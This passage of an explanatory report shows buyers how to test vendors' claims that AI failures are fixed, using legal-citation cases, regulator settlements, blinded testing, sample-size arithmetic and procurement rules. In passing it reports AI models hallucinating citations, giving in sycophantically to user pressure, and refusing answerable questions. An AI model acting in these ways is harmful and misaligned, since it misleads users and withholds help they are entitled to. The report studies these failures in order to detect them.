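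A court case shows that the newer CoCounsel can still fail. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, examined two briefs that a lawyer had drafted with the version his office acquired in August 2025. The cases they cited were real, but three quotations appeared in none of the sources, and the briefs misdescribed two rulings, reversing the meaning of one. The lawyer had worked on the first draft for six hours without noticing. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to start again. One case can't establish an error rate, but these are the inconspicuous errors that Bender predicted.

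By October 2026, one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) attributes the reported incidents largely to consumer chatbots, not specialist legal products. The count also rises as more people use AI and more courts look for its mistakes, so it does not show that models are getting worse. More direct evidence comes from a study cited in *Commit or Abstain?*, which found that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

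### Promises that held up

Magesh and colleagues independently checked LexisNexis's narrower promise and confirmed that Lexis+ AI linked to real legal documents. This removes the kind of error that got the two New York lawyers into trouble, though a law firm still has to read the documents.

The tools also did well on questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the user's mistake, and sycophancy, or going along with such mistakes, contributed to no more than 6% of any tool's hallucinations. When one question relied on an outdated reading of a deadline, Lexis+ AI corrected it and cited the current law.

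OpenAI also kept its promise to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update, though restoring an earlier version is much easier than eliminating a failure.

### When regulators and courts step in

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000 (the same number). At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data. The Texas Attorney General's Office concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals.

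The September 2024 settlement included no fine, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. The company had to disclose its products' accuracy honestly, include certain information in its marketing and avoid misrepresenting what it sold, according to JD Supra's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*.

A buyer could have questioned the claim with simple arithmetic. Someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that such errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries. The result would also depend on what counted as "severe".

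The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought similar cases. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than tossing a coin. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2024 DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

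Courts can also hold the company that deploys a system responsible for its mistakes. A German court found Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries, according to a 2026 commentary that Willison quotes. Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed them about a refund, although Royle reports that the airline said the chatbot predated generative AI. An employer whose benefits chatbot wrongly promises 15 days of leave may not be able to pass the blame to the vendor.

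### Reading a percentage in an announcement

Even accurate percentages can mislead. Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor on a search test, which could mean a drop from 20 errors per 100 questions to nine, or from two to about one. Google was comparing the model with its own earlier model on its own benchmark. The percentage also doesn't show whether the model declines to answer when it doesn't know, which Gemini 3 Pro seldom did on AA-Omniscience.

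In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis used the first version of the Stanford study to claim that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. That was true, at 65% against 19%. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, and the two tools hallucinated on a similar share, about one in six.

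After the Vals AI test, the legal software company Alexi announced that its 80% accuracy gave it "a 9-point or 13% relative advantage" over lawyers, who scored 71%. Both numbers are right, since nine is about 13% of 71. The same result could also be described as falling short 31% less often, since lawyers were 29 points below a perfect score and Alexi was 20 points below.

Alexi compared itself with lawyers on accuracy, where ChatGPT also scored 80%. For unanswered questions, it compared itself with ChatGPT instead and reported that ChatGPT's rate was four times as high as its own. Vals AI counted eight unanswered questions for ChatGPT and two for Alexi, out of about 200, a difference of three percentage points. ChatGPT still earned partial credit on some of the eight by explaining what it could not find.

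A reduction in errors can also hide a rise in unanswered questions. Suppose the benefits chatbot's vendor announces a version with 60% fewer errors. Out of every 1,000 questions, the old version got 50 wrong and declined to answer another 50, while the new one gets 20 wrong and declines 150. The employer avoids 30 wrong answers, but the benefits office gets 100 more phone calls.

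## How can a buyer test a claim that a failure has been fixed?

A buyer can test a claimed fix by giving the old and new versions of a product the same few hundred questions from the buyer's own work. People then grade the answers without knowing which version each came from. The graders need to know the subject, but the calculations are simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. The US, the UK and the EU have all published guidance that includes parts of this method.

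### Running the test

Suppose the vendor of the benefits chatbot says its new version "eliminates hallucinations". The employer could ask its benefits office, or a consultant with no ties to the vendor, to run the following test.

1. Restate the claim as a rate on a named task. Nobody can check "eliminates hallucinations", but anyone with the handbook can check "fewer than 1% of answers about leave contradict the handbook". Write down the pass mark and the definition of an error before seeing any results.

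2. Record the version and settings. These include the model's full name with any date in it, the effort level, the system prompt, the tools and the date of the document collection. Test the live product, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model may behave differently from the service employees use, as Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out.

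3. Draw new questions from real work. Take a random sample of recent questions from employees and remove the names. Add extra questions about rarely used rules and report those results separately, since a good average can hide them. Someone who knows the handbook should write down the right answer to each question, and the clause that supports it, before either version answers.

4. Reword some of the questions. If the chatbot is right about "overseas adoption" but wrong about "adopting a child from abroad", the fix may be a narrow patch or the result of contamination. Vendors can often read the questions that pass through their service, so keep some unused for the next test.

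5. Put every question to both versions, remove anything that identifies the version, and shuffle the answers before grading. A second person should grade a sample, to show how often two graders agree. Another AI model can do a first round of grading cheaply, but it can make the same mistakes as the product, so people still need to check a sample of its verdicts.

6. Count wrong answers and needless refusals separately. A needless refusal is a failure to answer a question whose answer was in the documents. With both counts, the buyer can work out a cost-weighted score.

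### A test for each failure

A random sample of everyday questions may contain very few that provoke a failure the vendor claims to have fixed, so the test needs some questions aimed at each failure.

To test for hallucination, the employer can pick 100 questions and make a second copy of the handbook without the clauses that answer them. This copy should keep the related pages, so that the search can still find plausible but wrong material. With the full handbook, the chatbot should answer all 100 questions, and any refusal is needless. With the second copy, it should say that it found no answer and refer the employee to the benefits office, and any figure it gives instead is a hallucination.

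A test for sycophancy needs several turns. The tester writes five objections in advance, so that both versions face the same pressure. The first might only express doubt, the second cite a manager, and a later one say that the employee has already booked the flights. None of them gives a good reason to change the answer. The tester then measures the share of conversations in which each version gives up a right answer by the fifth objection. In a separate set of conversations, the employee should supply a newer page of the handbook that does change the figure, to check that the chatbot still accepts valid corrections.

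Counting is the cheapest of the four to test because a short program can write the questions and mark the answers. The program can generate lists of 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 dates in mixed formats, including some sick leave entries that the chatbot must not count. The longer lists and unfamiliar items, such as invented leave codes, matter most because a fix may work only on lists like those in the vendor's demonstration. At about a cent each, 3,000 questions would cost about $30.

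A calibration test compares the chatbot's stated confidence with how often it is right, and it needs many answers at each confidence level. If the chatbot is right about 90% of the time when it says 90%, it will usually get between 84 and 96 of 100 such answers right. With only 20 answers, getting just 16 right would not be surprising. The questions should include hard ones, because overconfidence shows up most clearly there.

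### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the new version answers 300 questions without an error. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, its error rate is unlikely to be well above 1%, but it could still be about 1%. For a chatbot that handles 1,000 questions a month, that would mean ten wrong answers a month. As a rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. A single error in 300 trials raises the highest plausible rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

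At five minutes per answer, grading 300 answers takes 25 hours and grading 3,000 takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Few buyers will pay for that, so buyers should be sceptical of a vendor that quotes a very low failure rate without saying how many answers it checked.

This arithmetic assumes that every question is a separate trial. Thirty questions with ten wordings each count as fewer than 300 separate trials, because the wordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would amount to 30 trials, and a run with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

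Comparing two versions takes more questions than many people expect. Suppose the old version gets 40 of 500 questions wrong (8%), and the new version gets 25 of another 500 wrong (5%). The vendor could truthfully announce 37.5% fewer errors. But some of that three-point difference could be luck. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from one sample of questions to another:

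√(0.08 × 0.92/500 + 0.05 × 0.95/500) ≈ 0.0156, or 1.56 percentage points

The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result:

3 ± 1.96 × 1.56 = 3 ± 3.05 percentage points

The true change could plausibly be anything from a worsening of about 0.05 percentage points to an improvement of about 6.05. This range just includes zero, so the test does not quite rule out that nothing has changed. But nearly all of the range is an improvement, so the test does not show that the fix failed either. The test was too small to settle the question. Even if the true failure rates were exactly 8% and 5%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about half the time. With about 1,060 questions for each version, it would do so about 80% of the time.

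A buyer can often get a clear answer with fewer questions by giving both versions the same ones. Suppose the old version gets 40 of 500 questions wrong and the new version gets 25 wrong, including 20 that the old version also got wrong. Only the 25 questions that one version got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. The new version did better on 20 of them and the old version on five. If the versions were equally good, each of those 25 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the result is strong evidence of an improvement. To run this test, the buyer needs each version's result on every question, not just the totals.

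The buyer should also choose the main measure in advance. If nothing has changed, a vendor that makes 20 comparisons can still expect about one to look conclusive by luck.

In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, applied more elaborate statistical methods to results from 22 leading language models. These methods often estimate the uncertainty in test scores more precisely, but a buyer with a few hundred questions can manage without them.

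### Questions for the vendor

Before paying for a test, the buyer can learn a lot from how the vendor answers questions about the fix. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a UK government guide, has a four-point scale for scoring such answers. "We have tested this" scores one because it is only an assertion. To score four, an answer must give the evidence, the safeguard in place, the person responsible for it and what would lead the team to revise it.

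| Question | Weak answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the system changed? | "We've upgraded the AI." | "The search now recognises synonyms. The model and the system prompt are the same as before." |
| What did the change cost? | "There's no downside." | "Answers take two seconds longer, and needless refusals rose from 4% to 9%." |
| Who tested it? | "Our own tests show 95% accuracy." | "An outside firm did, with 600 questions we hadn't seen. You can have the questions, answers and grades." |
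| Does the fix hold with tools off? | "The tools are always on." | "No. Without the counting tool, it gets 30% of long lists wrong. If the tool fails, the chatbot gives no total and says why." |
| What happens at the next update? | "You'll get every improvement automatically." | "You'll have both versions for 30 days. If the new one fails your test, you can stay on the old one while we fix it." |

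The first question helps the buyer work out what could undo the fix. A line in the system prompt may stop working when the developer replaces the model. Retraining may fix one failure but change other behaviour, so the buyer should test more than the original failure. An improved search can still fail, so the buyer should test what happens when it does.

A buyer can still accept a "no" to the question about tools if they understand that the fix depends on the tool and know what employees will see when the tool breaks.

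A vendor that rents its model from a developer may be unable to promise much about updates. According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A human-resources software firm whose product used that version could not have kept it running, whatever it had promised the employer. Zava suggests asking such a vendor for the developer's notice and its own plan for the change.

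### What official guidance requires

Government purchasing rules do not bind a private employer, but it can borrow their terms for its own contracts.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires US agencies to test AI products before buying them, as far as practicable. Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the product regularly afterwards, for example every quarter or twice a year. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use test data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to those data, which should be as close as possible to what the product handles in real use. The memo covers contracts put out to tender from the end of September 2025 and exempts common products such as word processors in which AI is only one feature.

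The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offer public bodies in the EU a template for acceptance tests. Under the clauses, the supplier must test the system before delivery, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the parties set in advance. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document. A lighter version is available for systems that are not high-risk.

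The template leaves the required level of accuracy blank, so the template's usefulness depends on what the buyer fills in. Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the official commentary gives little guidance on how to put the clauses into practice.

For a tool that gives staff non-critical advice, CDDO's guide suggests a default minimum of 85% accuracy on questions held back for testing, with unsupported claims on no more than 5% of typical requests. For advice to the public with real consequences, it suggests at least 92% accuracy and unsupported claims on no more than 2% of requests. The guide also sets minimum rates for correctly refusing unsafe or out-of-scope questions, at 90% and 95%. A service that falls below its minimum must pause. By the rule of three, a buyer would need about 150 answers with no unsupported claims to be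 confident that a tool meets the 2% limit.

The guide bans "silent updates" to the model for every service. When a supplier changes the model, a team running a lower-risk service should repeat its earlier tests and compare the results, while a team running a higher-risk service should pause it until it has passed again. Another UK government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, similarly advises teams to set a maximum error rate when they plan a project, keep records of versions, and retest whenever the model or its data change. It describes itself as a living tool and not a rigid standard.

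The US has gone further by putting rules on updates into contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for much of the federal government, and its new contract clause for AI products took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors have seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes outputs less truthful or otherwise degrades performance. The government may also run its own automated tests and stop using the model at any time.

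As Zava notes, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so employees may already be using a worse version when the notice arrives. The June draft required 30 days' notice before a planned material change, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), and a private buyer might prefer that term.

Before replacing a model, the contractor must also make "reasonable efforts" to let the government use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. That is long enough to grade 300 answers but probably not to write the questions, so the buyer should have the questions ready. If another company controls when the model is retired, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide early access to the replacement.

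The GSA's AI contract clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A private buyer needs a similar provision, or the vendor's standard terms may override the rights it negotiated. The GSA adopted the clause as a departure from its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may still change.

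Monitoring provisions vary in what triggers a new check. Under the EU clauses, the buyer may audit once a year and after any "substantial modification", which also requires the supplier to reassess the system. But that term covers only unplanned changes that affect compliance with the clauses or alter the system's purpose. A supplier could argue that replacing the model does neither, so a buyer should name model changes explicitly. Vought encourages but does not oblige US agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old one if it fails.

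Standards bodies offer more help with running tests than with designing them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide from January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The guide is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also wants it to inform purchasing decisions. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover building one's own tests or interpreting the results, both of which a buyer still has to do.

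### Working around a failure or waiting for a fix

Even a real fix may arrive late, and the failure costs money until then. The buyer can compare that cost with the cost of changing how people use the product.

Suppose the benefits chatbot still wrongly answers 20 of the 50 questions it receives each month about rarely used rules. If each error costs an average of $150 to correct, the employer loses $3,000 a month. The vendor promises a fix in six months.

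Meanwhile, the employer could add a software filter that sends questions about rare rules straight to the benefits office. The filter costs $2,000 to set up, and each referral costs $12 in staff time. The filter catches 45 of the 50 questions about rare rules, but it also refers 30 routine questions that the chatbot would have answered correctly. The chatbot still answers the other five questions about rare rules and gets two of them wrong.

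| | Wait for the fix | Refer rare questions |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $0 | $2,000 |
| Referrals each month | $0 | $900 |
| Errors each month | $3,000 | $300 |
| Total over six months | $18,000 | $9,200 |
| Total if the fix takes a year | $36,000 | $16,400 |

The referrals save $1,800 a month, so they pay for themselves in just over a month. Waiting would be cheaper only if the fix arrived before then. If each error cost only $40 to correct, the failure would cost $800 a month and the referrals would cost more than they saved.

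A workaround also makes sense when a cheap tool can do the job reliably. Code that adds up leave dates will keep working after the developer replaces the model, as long as the software passes it the right dates. Waiting makes more sense when a workaround would mean rebuilding the product, or when the buyer can already test a version with the fix.

The employer should repeat the comparison when the fix arrives. If its own test shows that the new version gets only 10% of the rare questions wrong, errors would cost $750 a month without referrals. That is less than the $1,200 a month the employer spends with referrals, so it could switch the filter off.
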